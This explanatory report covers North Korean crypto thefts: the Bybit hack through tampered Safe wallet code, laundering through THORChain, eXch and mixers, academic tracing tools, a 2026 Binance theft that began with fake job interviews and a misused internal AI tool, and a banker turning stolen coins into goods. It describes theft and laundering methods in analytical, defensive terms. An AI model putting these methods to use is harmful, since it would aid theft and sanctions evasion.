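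The hackers altered the code of Safe's web page at 15:29 UTC on 19 February, according to the timeline in Netlas's *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution*. The page still worked normally for Safe's customers other than Bybit. The hackers carried out the theft at 14:13 on 21 February and restored the clean code two minutes later. Mondo Visione's *Bybit Incident Update* (2025) carries Bybit's statement from that day, in which the exchange said it noticed the problem at about 12:30. That time must be wrong if Netlas's timeline is right.

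Bybit published a separate investigation by the security company Sygnia, which traced the attack to Safe's cloud storage and found no break-in at Bybit, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). DL News reported that a third company, Verichains, reached the same conclusion.

### What the signers approved

The wallet was a smart contract in two parts. One part held the coins and a pointer to the other, which contained the rules, including one requiring three signatures. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the hack.

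Bybit's signers meant to make a routine transfer of ether to an online wallet. When a signer clicked to approve it, the altered page sent a different request to the signing device and then put the original details back on the screen. The request that all three signed changed the pointer instead of moving coins. The wallet now followed a program the hackers had written, which let them withdraw everything.

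According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the altered code changed the transfer's destination. If that were all it did, Bybit would have lost only the coins in that transfer rather than everything in the wallet.

In The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis described the theft as an exploit through an outside supplier, which fits the forensic reports. Some accounts instead treat it as a case of leaked keys. Chainalysis's annual analysis, republished by Asia Times, attributes 88% of losses in the first quarter of 2025 to private key compromises, a share that is possible only if Bybit is included. The distinction matters because the usual protection against leaked keys is a cold wallet with several signers, which Bybit already had.

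### Why three signatures gave so little protection

Extra signers add little security when they all see the same false information, as apparently happened at WazirX. Investigators found the altered code in the browsers of all three Bybit signers, according to Cryptonewz's *Bybit Releases Forensic Report Linking $1.5B Hack to Safe Wallet Compromise*.

Their signing devices offered a better check, because the hackers had not tampered with them. Some devices can't display the details of a request, so their owners sign blind. Others display the main parts, and one part of this request had an unusual value. But the crucial instruction appeared as a long string of characters that few people could interpret, and Bybit had approved a legitimate request of the same type in January. Rivas and colleagues concluded that Bybit's signers trusted the website and approved the request without checking it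 carefully. Software that looks for unusual transactions might not have caught the fraud either. Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, said in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that transactions can appear normal when a hacker has gained access through deception.

If each of the three signers had independently had a 30% chance of noticing the odd value on a device, there would have been about a 66% chance that at least one of them noticed it. The extra signatures would then have helped, but only because each signer checked something the hackers could not alter.

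Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers. Its requests would have been easier to read, and the hackers could not have replaced its program. They also suggest an internal service that checks signed requests against fixed rules. The Wilson Center recommends simulating each transaction before signing it and delaying large withdrawals. To prevent this theft, the delay would also have had to cover changes to the wallet's program, because the request that let the hackers replace the program did not withdraw any funds.

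### Swapping the tokens and spreading the ether

The hackers started by selling the tokens, which made up about a fifth of the stolen value. These included stETH, which represents ether that its owner has locked up to help run the Ethereum network. Cryptonewz's *Bybit Hack Proceeds May Now Be Routed Through Mixers* reported Elliptic's explanation that the hackers sold the tokens quickly because issuers can sometimes freeze or take back their tokens, but nobody can do that with ether. The team behind another of the stolen tokens, cmETH, did recover 15,000 of them, worth about $43 million, according to Unlock Blockchain.

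Next, the hackers spread the ether across many addresses. By early afternoon on 24 February, they had moved 14.5% of the stolen assets out of the first set of addresses, according to Elliptic's analysis in The Daily Hodl (2025). The analysis company Nansen traced the coins through five successive transfers and thousands of addresses that had each received more than $100,000. At that point the hackers still held most of the money.

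Moving coins between addresses hid very little because the ledger is public. Researchers identified the first addresses within 18 minutes, according to the security company Hacken. But thousands of transfers gave exchange staff and investigators far more to check before they could freeze anything. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* estimates that the hackers laundered at least $160 million in the first 48 hours.

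### Into bitcoin through THORChain

The hackers turned most of the ether into bitcoin on THORChain, a network of about 100 independent operators that swaps coins between ledgers without asking users who they are. To make a swap, a user sends ether to an address that the operators control jointly, with a note giving a bitcoin address. The operators' computers detect the payment and send bitcoin of the same value, minus a fee, from a shared pool to that address.

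By 4 March, 11 days after the theft, the hackers had converted 417,348 ether, or 83% of the total, into bitcoin. They had spread the bitcoin across 6,954 addresses, an average of 1.71 each, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit CEO says $1 billion of stolen assets still trackable*. By 20 March the share in bitcoin had reached 86.29%, the Wilson Center reports.

THORChain was much better at converting the money than at hiding it. *Bridging the Opacity* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the notes telling THORChain where to send coins are public. An investigator can therefore often follow a swap from one ledger to the other. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said on 4 March that 77% of the stolen funds were still traceable and 20% had "gone dark".

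Most of the untraceable money went through eXch, an exchange that let people swap coins anonymously. Cryptonewz (2025) puts the amount at 79,655 ether, about 16% of the total. Another 40,233 ether passed through a service run by the exchange OKX, and some of that probably makes up the rest of the untraceable 20%.

It is less clear why the hackers wanted bitcoin. The Wilson Center says it is harder to trace than ether because each payment spends particular earlier coins, which investigators must follow like individual banknotes. But ether can also be hard to trace, because each Ethereum address has a single running balance. *FLOWSHIELD* (Fu, Deppeler and colleagues, 2026) describes an address in the Bybit case that sent on 89 ether. The money could have come from an earlier transfer of 58 ether or from a swap of about $200,000 in a stablecoin, and the ledger does not show which. The hackers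 may have chosen bitcoin because it is easy to sell in large amounts.

The thieves also ended up with less than the reported value of the theft. The 83% they converted was worth about $1.2 billion on the day of the theft, but Zhou valued it at about $1 billion on 4 March. Most of the difference must have come from the fall in ether's price, because THORChain's fees are estimated at only a few million dollars.

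### Mixing and selling the bitcoin

Two days after the theft, Elliptic said that the hackers would probably use mixers next, but that the amount stolen would make this difficult. Few mixers have enough honest users to hide a billion dollars.

The hackers were using mixers by 20 March. By late May they had sent $247.5 million through Wasabi Wallet, a program that combines several people's bitcoin payments into one transaction, according to *Bybit hack update* (Poddar, 2025). They had also put ether through Tornado Cash and Railgun. Investigators could no longer trace about $644 million, nearly half of the stolen money.

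The last stage is selling the coins to over-the-counter (OTC) traders and other dealers. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* says North Korea's stolen coins are often converted from bitcoin into USDT on the Tron blockchain, then sent to Chinese laundering networks. Elliptic estimated that more than $1 billion of the Bybit money had been laundered within six months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*. The money can then pass through crime gangs, human intermediaries and cash. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) says investigators must then look beyond the blockchain.

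The Wilson Center identifies three moments when someone might freeze the money: when the thieves buy bitcoin, when they buy a stablecoin, and when they cash out at an exchange. THORChain's operators could have acted at the first but didn't.

### The 45-day cycle

Chainalysis examined major North Korean thefts from 2022 to 2025 and found that the stolen coins usually move in three waves over about 45 days. In the first five days, flows to DeFi services rise by 370% and flows to mixers by 135 to 150%. From day 6 to day 10, more of the coins reach bridges and exchanges, including exchanges with few identity checks. From day 20 to day 45, they move towards services that can convert them to ordinary money. Many of these are Chinese-language "guarantee" services, such as Huione and Tudou Danbao, which hold the payment in a deal between strangers until both sides have delivered.

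These percentages measure how much each flow grew, not how much money went to each service, so a 370% rise could still represent a small sum.

North Korea's launderers also use smaller transfers than other thieves. Just over 60% of their volume moves in transfers under $500,000, while other thieves send over 60% of theirs in transfers of $1 million or more. The Bybit money only partly followed the usual pattern.

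| Days after the theft | Usual pattern, according to Chainalysis | The Bybit money |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | DeFi services and mixers | Tokens sold for ether; 14.5% of the assets moved on by day 3 |
| 6–10 | Exchanges, bridges and more mixing | 83% converted to bitcoin by day 11 |
| 20–45 | Guarantee services, instant exchanges and Chinese laundering networks | Mixers in use by day 27 |
| After 45 | Some coins stay untouched for months or years | Nearly half untraceable by day 95 |

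The hackers seem to have done most of their mixing later than usual, perhaps because of the amount involved. They also needed longer to finish. If they laundered $1 billion in six months, they averaged about $5.5 million a day. At that rate, they could launder roughly $250 million in 45 days, which is more than the proceeds of a typical North Korean theft but less than the amount stolen from Bybit.

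Chainalysis thinks the cycle has lasted for years because North Korea has little access to the financial system and depends on particular helpers. This is plausible, but the cycle may reflect how the helpers work more than how the hackers do. If Barnhart is right that the hackers sell their coins to Chinese criminals almost immediately, the buyers do most of the later laundering. Chainalysis acknowledges that it cannot see some of these sales on the ledger. For example, a hacker can sell a wallet by handing over its private key, without moving any coins.

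### Could THORChain and eXch have refused the money?

eXch could have refused. It was an ordinary exchange with an operator, and Bybit asked it to stop, but by 24 February it had already swapped more than $75 million of the stolen money. Elliptic later put the total at about $200 million, according to Hacken. eXch has since closed.

THORChain is a harder case because no single person runs it. On 26 February some of its operators halted ether trading on the network, but others overturned the halt within 30 minutes, according to DL News' *Thorchain watched Lazarus launder $900m in stolen crypto*. Oleg Petrov, a THORChain developer, said in ForkLog that a halt took three votes to impose and four to cancel. A developer known as Pluto, who had supported the halt, then left the project.

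CoinDesk's *Inside North Korea’s Favorite Crypto Laundering Tool* reports that the operators also turned down FBI requests to block the money. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the wallet company MetaMask, calculated in March that the hackers had used THORChain to launder $900 million. By April the estimate had risen to nearly $1.2 billion, about 85% of the stolen money.

John-Paul Thorbjornsen, who founded THORChain, argued that operators are not there to judge who uses the network. The entrepreneur Erik Voorhees made a similar point in The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?*, noting that Bitcoin miners and Ethereum's computers had processed the thieves' transactions too. The comparison is weak because miners record payments between other people, whereas THORChain's operators accepted stolen ether and paid for it from a pool they controlled. They had also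 paused lending that January to keep the network from becoming insolvent, so they were willing to intervene when their own system was in danger.

Thorbjornsen also said that operators could have stopped the hackers only by stopping every swap. That may have been true on 26 February, but he said soon afterwards that operators could now install a filter for sanctioned addresses. Petrov had written code to block the hackers' funds. The hackers could have evaded a filter by moving their coins to new addresses before anyone listed those addresses. But having to keep moving the coins would have slowed them down, and investigators could have used the extra time to warn exchanges.

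His best argument was that the hackers would have gone to a competitor. But Chainflip, a smaller competitor, changed its software to keep them out, according to Cryptonewz's *Chainalysis Links Bybit’s $1.46 Billion Loss to North Korean Hackers*. Moving more than a billion dollars through the remaining competitors would probably have taken longer and cost the hackers more.

DL News' *Inside DeFi exchanges caught in North Korea's $1.4bn laundering spree* reports that some people object to any such blocking because they think it undermines the principle that anyone can use DeFi without permission. Operators who can block a thief can also block a dissident if a government orders them to. That risk is real, though THORChain's operators already had the power to halt trading and chose not to use it here.

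The operators also made about $5.5 million in fees from the swaps, or 0.6% of the $900 million, according to DL News. Shared equally among 100 operators, that would be $55,000 each. CoinDesk later estimated more than $12 million, which includes earnings by the developers of wallets that connect to THORChain.

These profits could matter in court. Riccardo Spagni, a former lead maintainer of the privacy-focused cryptocurrency Monero, told DL News that American authorities had pursued Tornado Cash's developers partly because they earned money from North Korea's use of it. The appeals court ruling on Tornado Cash would probably do little to protect THORChain's operators, because it covered programs that nobody can change or stop. Many of the operators are publicly known and live in the United States, but DL News found no sign in March 2025 that anyone was investigating them.

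THORChain has stayed open. The thieves who robbed KelpDAO were sending money through it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026).

### What academic researchers could trace

The Bybit theft left an unusually large public record of laundering, and most of the research on it deals with tracing money across bridges. Lin and colleagues examined 131 bridges and related services and found that only 22 consistently let outsiders look up both halves of a transfer.

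Matching payments by amount and time often fails on THORChain, because one payment can have several plausible matches and some swaps take a long time to finish. Lin and colleagues therefore built XSPLICER, a program that reads a bridge's public documentation and works out which identifiers appear on both ledgers. In tests on seven bridges, it found the right match for 92.5% of transfers. In the Bybit case, it identified 754 illicit transfers worth $105.6 million, about 9% of what CoinDesk says passed through THORChain.

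In *LOCARD*, Yu and Knottenbelt (2026) used AI agents to investigate payments in groups. Suppose three suspicious bitcoin payments each have five possible sources on Ethereum. If the same address funded one possible source of each payment, it may well have funded all three payments. The agents accurately traced selected parts of the Bybit money, but Yu and Knottenbelt did not try to trace all of it. They also published a dataset of more than 151,000 THORChain transfers from 2025 that others can use to test tracing methods.

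*CONNEX* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes another program, which found a much smaller part of the trail, a Solana address that had received $1 million in USDC from the theft.

Researchers also need to know which addresses belong to the launderers. Etherscan labels more than 70 accounts connected with the theft, but public labels mostly mark the addresses where stolen money starts out. *RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to trace the money further and identify accounts that looked suspicious. The model's judgements matched experts' judgements 84.1% of the time. This could save investigators a lot of work, but an exchange that froze accounts based only on the model's judgements would make many mistakes.

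Fu and colleagues' FLOWSHIELD did better at recognising individual laundering transactions. It averaged an F1 score of 98% on three datasets, one built from the Bybit theft. F1 combines the share of flagged transactions that are really laundering with the share of laundering transactions that the program finds. The test can only use transactions that someone has already labelled, so the score does not show how well the program would find money that investigators have lost track of.

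Zhou could still trace 77% of the Bybit money after the hackers had made most of their swaps on THORChain, so bridges were also not where investigators lost track of most of it. The $247.5 million that later disappeared through Wasabi Wallet was already in bitcoin, and better matching across bridges would not have shown who received it.

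## The 2026 Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, more than four times the size of the Bybit theft. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied involvement. The hackers reached a program that signs transactions automatically, whereas at Bybit they had deceived three people into signing.

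Most of the public account of the break-in comes from a report that Binance published on 3 November. The exchange has hired a security company to check its findings, and some details may still change. In its first notice, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance suspected one engineer's laptop, but the later report describes three compromised engineers. Greig reported that Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers' tools had destroyed themselves and their traces as they went.

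### From a search advertisement to the wallet engineers

In June an engineer who helped run Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers. The engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the hackers knew the engineer's role and who else worked on the wallets. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest timeline.

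In September someone posing as a project director approached another Binance software engineer through a job site, where the engineer's profile named Binance as the employer. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. Someone posing as the company's chief executive held the next interview, though the company did not exist. Near the end, the engineer was told to download a test assignment onto a work computer. Setting up the assignment ran malicious code, which Binance's security software did not detect.

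Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, or about one every five days. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that employers should expect staff to interview for other jobs on company time and control what work laptops can download and run. He admitted that developers' laptops are among the hardest to restrict, because developers need to install and run unfamiliar code.

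On 20 October the hackers used the job seeker's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more machines. One belonged to a programmer on the wallet team, and the other to the wallet engineer whose computer they had first infected in June. That computer had been replaced in June, which removed the malware, but on the engineer's current machine the hackers found a token that let its holder start new programs on Binance's servers.

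### Four hours on 29 October

Between 17:15 and 19:56 UTC on 29 October, the hackers logged on to the programmer's computer, used the stolen token to start a program of their own and launched the attack. They targeted the service that signs payments from Binance's wallets (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). An exchange needs such a service because employees could not approve every customer's withdrawal by hand. A hacker who can make the service sign his requests does not need a copy of the private keys.

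The hackers took the first coins at 20:05. Within four minutes, they had taken 233.46 million XRP from five hot wallets, and about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP from others. These first transfers were worth almost $400 million. Binance received an alert and began to investigate, but the hackers then took about $1.4 billion in bitcoin as well.

At 20:24 a single transaction took about $2.5 billion from one of Binance's main Ethereum hot wallets, according to the security company Blockaid, whose analysis appears in Chinese in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026). Including the first transfers, at least 45% of the stolen money had gone within 20 minutes. Ten more hot wallets on four blockchains sent coins to the same address over the next 12 minutes. Blockaid's alarm went off less than two minutes after the $2.5 billion transaction, too late to save that money.

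Blockaid concluded that the hackers had obtained the wallet's private key, while Binance said it had found no evidence of a leaked key. The ledger alone cannot show which is correct, because a stolen key and a misused signing service produce signatures that look the same. Binance's explanation is more likely, since its investigators could examine the servers as well as the ledger. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* also points to a compromise of the signing system.

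### Why suspending withdrawals did not stop it

Binance suspended withdrawals that evening, but the last unauthorised transfer took place at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the response. Suspending withdrawals stops customers from taking their coins off the exchange, but the hackers were not using customer accounts. They had also gained control of some wallets, and that control did not depend on further withdrawals.

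They did this with an Ethereum feature called EIP-7702. Coins normally leave an Ethereum address only when someone signs that particular payment with the address's private key. With EIP-7702, whoever holds the key can instead sign one authorisation that gives a smart contract control of the address. The contract can then move the coins by its own rules until the keyholder signs another authorisation to replace or cancel the first.

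Suppose Ana keeps 100 USDT at an Ethereum address and a thief tricks her into signing such an authorisation. The thief's contract can then take the coins without another signature, so refusing to sign more payments does not protect her. She has to cancel the authorisation before the contract uses it.

Binance was in a similar position, but with far more money and many wallets. The hackers had prepared a contract that sent a wallet's contents to them. According to Blockaid, while they still controlled the $2.5 billion wallet, they also used it to empty another Binance account run by a smart contract. Binance counted 50 signing transactions in this part of the attack. It had no ready procedure for cancelling the authorisations and had to develop one during the theft.

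It is unclear how much of the money was taken after Binance suspended withdrawals. A prepared way to cancel authorisations would have saved some of it, but probably not the first few billion dollars, which went too quickly for people to react. To protect those, the signing service itself would have had to refuse requests, for example by limiting how much it signed away in an hour or by never giving an unfamiliar contract control of a wallet. After the Bybit theft, Rivas and colleagues had suggested checking signed requests against fixed rules. Such rules would help only if they could not be changed with a token stolen from an engineer.

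Binance also kept a lot of money in hot wallets, more than four times the $1.46 billion that the Bybit hackers reached by getting past a cold wallet's signers. Keeping less in these online wallets would have limited the loss whatever transactions the hackers signed, but Binance needs enough there to cover withdrawals, which can reach billions within days.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the theft range from $5.5 billion to $6.43 billion. Blockaid's figure is the lowest because it was early and covered only six blockchains. TRM Labs covered ten, and Elliptic covered 11, according to 蕃新聞's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Elliptic's report. The FBI's "more than $6 billion", reported in NewsBTC's *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to TraderTraitor and Urges Crypto Infrastructure Vigilance* (2026), is a rounded figure.

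| Who counted | Total | Blockchains covered |
|---|---|---|
| Blockaid, 30 October | At least $5.5 billion | 6 |
| FBI, 31 October | More than $6 billion | Not stated |
| Binance, 3 November | $6.34 billion | Not stated |
| TRM Labs | $6.36 billion | 10 |
| Chainalysis, 30 October | $6.4 billion | Not stated |
| Elliptic, 2 November | $6.43 billion | 11 |

The prices used to value the coins could explain most of the remaining differences. By Elliptic's count, 54% of the stolen money was in stablecoins, and the other $2.97 billion was in coins whose prices change by the minute. A 3% difference in the prices used for those coins would change the total by $89 million, almost the whole gap between Binance's figure and Elliptic's. Bitcoin fell by more than 4% after the theft, according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). The disagreement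 is therefore small, and $6.3 billion to $6.4 billion is a good estimate of the gross proceeds.

### A new wallet every 25 seconds

The Bybit hackers had stolen mostly ether, which nobody can freeze. More than half of the Binance money was in stablecoins, so the thieves had to exchange these before the issuers froze them. They were too slow for most of the stablecoins, and issuers and others froze about $2.85 billion. But the thieves swapped about $786 million in stablecoins first. They exchanged about $434 million in USDT for ether on decentralised exchanges and $234 million for TRX, the currency of the Tron blockchain. They also deposited $59.9 million in USDT with the lending service Aave as security for a loan of 19,762 ether, which they had no reason to repay because the security was stolen.

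They then split up the money faster than in earlier cases. By the morning of 2 November, Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions on 11 blockchains. That is one new wallet every 25 seconds for three and a half days. Elliptic warned exchanges that a wallet that passes a check could receive stolen money hours later. At this rate, a list of suspicious addresses updated hourly could be missing up to 144 new wallets just before each update.

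But these counts exaggerate how much of the money was moving. About 32,000 of the transactions were on Tron, where the hackers had spread 684.6 million TRX over some 7,700 addresses. Each dollar on Tron had been transferred about nine times on average, and the hackers had moved at least $147 million from there to other blockchains. The 18,270 stolen bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion, had barely moved and were held in 19 addresses. Of the ether, 89% was in nine addresses and had not moved since 30 October.

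By Elliptic's figures, $2.85 billion was frozen and $3.24 billion was still in addresses it linked to the theft, so only about $340 million, or 5% of the total, had apparently moved beyond those addresses. The same calculation with TRM Labs' figures gives nearly $1.3 billion. The two companies may have counted on different days or disagreed about which addresses still belonged to the hackers. By either estimate, the hackers had divided up the money much faster than they could turn it into cash.

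Elliptic expected the rest to take the usual route through bitcoin to OTC traders, in small batches over several months. It thought North Korea very probably still held the coins that had not moved, and that Chinese launderers might already have those that had. This partly contradicts Barnhart's view that TraderTraitor hands over stolen coins almost at once. The ledger can't confirm either view, but Elliptic's seems more likely for the large balances, because few buyers could pay for $3 billion in coins that every large exchange was watching for.

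By 2 November only about 28 bitcoin, worth $2.2 million, had been mixed through coinjoins, the kind of shared transaction that Wasabi Wallet creates. On 26 November *Binance hack* (Reiner, 2026) reported Elliptic's finding that a coordinator called Kruw was mixing "nearly all" the stolen funds and refused to block them. A coordinator runs the server that arranges these transactions for Wasabi's users. "Nearly all" probably refers to the stolen bitcoin, or to the part of it that the hackers were mixing at the time, because much of the $6.4 billion stolen was frozen or was not in bitcoin.

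If they do mix most of the bitcoin this way, the total will be more than five times the $247.5 million that the Bybit hackers sent through Wasabi. Most of the bitcoin leaving the coinjoins would then be stolen, as in a Tornado Cash pool where a thief made nearly all the deposits. An exchange could treat any large payment from these coinjoins as suspicious without knowing whose it was, though this would also affect honest users.

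### Did the hackers use AI?

Blockaid says advanced AI models played a part in the theft. Teng also listed "AI techniques" among the hackers' methods, but he may have meant only that they misused Binance's own AI tool. Binance's report has nearly the same list, with "compromised internal AI tooling" in place of "AI techniques".

Blockaid's reconstruction of the theft relies largely on the ledger, which records what the wallets signed and when. The ledger can show that the hackers prepared their contract carefully, but not whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The five months of preparation included interviews, a fake company and a long wait for the right access. TraderTraitor could already do all this before advanced AI models were available. It is also unknown whether the hackers used AI to create the "chief executive" on the video call.

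The laundering provides better evidence, and it suggests that ordinary programs moved the funds. Elliptic found transfers at fixed intervals and in preset amounts. When a transfer failed, the system tried it again. New methods appeared in stages every few hours, and the activity paused at what looked like breaks in a human working day. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) also reports that Elliptic found no evidence of AI agents making decisions. Tom Robinson, one of Elliptic's founders, thought the process was probably automated with people overseeing it.

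The speed does not contradict this. The hackers averaged about 480 transactions an hour, and a simple script can manage even the peak of 1,300 an hour on Tron, or about one every three seconds. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, told Greig that the hackers had procedures ready to start the next stage as soon as a wallet received money, which describes rules written in advance. A capable AI agent would probably have tried to find out why a transfer had failed before repeating it.

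Elliptic's evidence only concerns how the laundering programs ran. The hackers could also have used an AI model to write those programs, plan the theft or draft messages to the engineers, and the ledger would not show it. A large hacking group in 2026 very likely used AI for some of this work, but nobody has published evidence that the theft would have failed without it.

The security executive Ori Segal takes a different view in The Jerusalem Post. He argues that the only new thing about the theft was Binance's own AI tool, and that the hackers could have carried out the other steps without AI. Binance's timeline largely supports him. The tool helped the hackers get from the job seeker's computer to the two wallet engineers' machines, which they needed to get the token and the route to the signing service.

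Binance has not explained exactly how the tool gave the thieves access. Companies often let such tools read files, run commands and connect to other systems, and anyone who takes over an employee's account may inherit everything the tool is allowed to do. An ordinary program for managing computers could create the same risk, so the tool's permissions may matter more than its use of AI. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that it also saw the permissions as a problem.

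Segal goes slightly too far in calling the AI tool the only novelty. None of the earlier thefts described here involved EIP-7702 authorisations, which explain much of Binance's difficulty in stopping the transfers. Still, the public evidence of AI's role is much stronger for the victim's tool than for the hackers' own tools.

### How Binance covered the losses

On 30 October Binance promised to cover all losses from company money and SAFU, its emergency fund. By 3 November it had nearly finished replacing the missing coins, using its corporate treasury and two insurance funds, according to Claims Journal. The company and its owners therefore bore the loss rather than its customers. If Binance recovers everything that was frozen, its loss will fall to about $3.5 billion.

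Customers could not withdraw anything for almost two days, and many left when Binance began reopening withdrawals on 1 November. IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) put net withdrawals at $4.72 billion, while a Bloomberg headline gave $3.6 billion, perhaps for a shorter period. If the higher figure is right, the theft and withdrawals together took about $11 billion out of Binance in less than a week. By 3 November, hourly deposits had begun to exceed withdrawals.

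The exchange restored its services gradually. Smith (2026) reported in *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* that customers would have to wait until 13 November to withdraw six coins, including Litecoin. Binance had enough money of its own to survive the loss, whereas DMM Bitcoin had closed after losing about one-twentieth as much.

### KelpDAO and Bitget

The Binance theft overshadowed two others in 2026 that would have stood out in most earlier years. The FBI blames TraderTraitor for taking nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April. Greig reports that the exchange Bitget said in October that North Korean hackers had stolen more than $387 million from it. That attribution comes from the victim, so it is less certain than the FBI's.

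Bitget's loss was larger than any theft blamed on North Korea from 2018 to 2024, except Ronin and the doubtful case of Coincheck. But the two thefts together brought in about $680 million, roughly a ninth of what the hackers took from Binance in one evening.

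## Sim Hyon Sop and the conversion of stolen coins into goods

To buy imports with stolen coins, North Korea needs people abroad who can exchange the coins for ordinary money and pay suppliers without revealing that North Korea is the customer. American prosecutors accuse Sim Hyon Sop, a North Korean banker, of doing this. The charges they made public in April 2023 trace a little of the stolen money to the goods it bought, which few public records do. No court has tested the charges because Sim is still at large.

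### A banker abroad

Sim worked in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for a subsidiary of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Wanted by the FBI for $7 million*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes him as a graduate of an elite Pyongyang university who speaks English and Chinese. Ryu Hyun-woo, a North Korean diplomat in Kuwait who defected in 2019, said Sim had told him about moving money between countries and shell companies and paying brokers to hide its source. The UAE cancelled Sim's residence visa in 2019, but the pandemic delayed his departure by nearly three years. The US Treasury thinks he then went to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

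The same article says more than 50 North Korean bankers like Sim were working abroad in mid-2024. In 2020, the United States accused 28 North Korean and five Chinese bankers of hiding $2.5 billion in transactions behind more than 250 front companies, according to Babchinetskaya's *28 North Korean and 5 Chinese Bankers Accused* (2020).

### Tobacco, stolen coins and wages

In the largest case against Sim, prosecutors say he and his partners used front companies and false documents to buy leaf tobacco for North Korea's state cigarette makers. American banks processed at least 310 of the payments, worth about $74 million, without knowing that North Korea was the customer. The cigarette makers may have earned up to $700 million from the tobacco. The summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Sim Hyon-Sop, et al* mentions no cryptocurrency, though some press accounts confuse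 this case with Sim's cryptocurrency dealings. The purchases ran from 2009 to 2019, so Sim's methods for paying suppliers predate North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Representative Charged in Crypto Laundering Conspiracies* describes a second case, in which Sim allegedly used stolen coins to buy goods. According to the department, Sim sent instructions to someone who used the online name "Jammy Chen". Chen recruited two over-the-counter traders, Wu Huihui in mainland China and Cheng Hung Man in Hong Kong. The traders took the coins and found front companies in Hong Kong, which paid for the goods in dollars. The goods included tobacco and communications equipment bought in 2018, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Indicts Four Men in Scheme to Launder Cryptocurrency for North Korea* (2023).

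The charges involve a small sum. *Indictments and sanctions against NK FTB employee*, in the newsletter Prohibited Transactions, puts it at about $800,000 and suggests that the coins came from NiceHash, the Slovenian company that lost about $75 million in December 2017. If both points are right, the charges cover about 1% of what the hackers took.

The third case covers IT workers' wages. Sim allegedly laundered more than $24 million between 2021 and early 2023, including at least $12 million earned by the workers. According to the Department of Justice, some of the wages reached him through Kim Sang Man, the head of the defence ministry's software company, Chinyong. The department seized $7.74 million tied to the scheme.

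### Sanctions on Sim and his partners

The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Sim, Wu and Cheng in April 2023 (*Treasury Targets Actors Facilitating Illicit DPRK Financial Activity*). South Korea also sanctioned Sim. In December 2024 the Treasury sanctioned two Chinese nationals in the UAE, Lu Huaying and Zhang Jian, and their front company, Green Alpine Trading. Radio Free Asia's *US sanctions 2 Chinese nationals over money laundering to support North Korea* (2024) reports that they had laundered millions of dollars in a network that Sim ran. The State Department offers up to $7 million for information leading to Sim's arrest, according to CyberScoop.

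These measures make it harder for the men to use banks that depend on dollars, but only China could arrest those who live there. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says that from 2023 onwards its member governments gave China the names, photographs and bank details of several traders, including Wu and Cheng. China did not indicate that it had acted on this information. Its foreign ministry told the Wall Street Journal that it was unaware of Sim's activities and opposed unilateral American sanctions.

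### How a coin pays for a radio

Sim allegedly used the usual route. Suppose he has 1 million USDT and wants to buy radios. He sends the coins to an OTC trader, who keeps 5% and pays $950,000 to a trading company in Hong Kong from money he already has there. The company orders $900,000 worth of radios in its own name, keeps $50,000 as its fee and ships the radios to Dandong, where a lorry takes them across the border into North Korea. The manufacturer and its bank see only an order from Hong Kong.

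The trader now has 1 million USDT to sell. China limits how much money its citizens can send abroad, so some of them will pay yuan for coins they can use abroad. Traders can therefore pay North Korea in yuan inside China, without an international bank transfer.

The Monitoring Team found that traders often pay this yuan into accounts attached to UnionPay cards, China's main bank cards. The accounts are usually in Chinese citizens' names but under North Korean control. Jon Chang Hyok, one of the three hackers the United States indicted in 2020, held one such account under a false name at a bank in Dandong. In 2017 a Chinese trader sold stolen bitcoin and paid the proceeds into it.

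Sim's case may be unusual because the payments were in dollars. They passed through American banks, which gave prosecutors records and a reason to bring charges. If most traders now pay in yuan, American court cases will reveal much less about what North Korea buys.

### What the brokers charge

Published accounts contain little about the brokers' prices. The Monitoring Team says only that a trader receives "a cut". Michael Barnhart, the researcher who thinks TraderTraitor sells its coins almost at once, told Greig that the launderers pay either a lump sum or a percentage, but gave no numbers.

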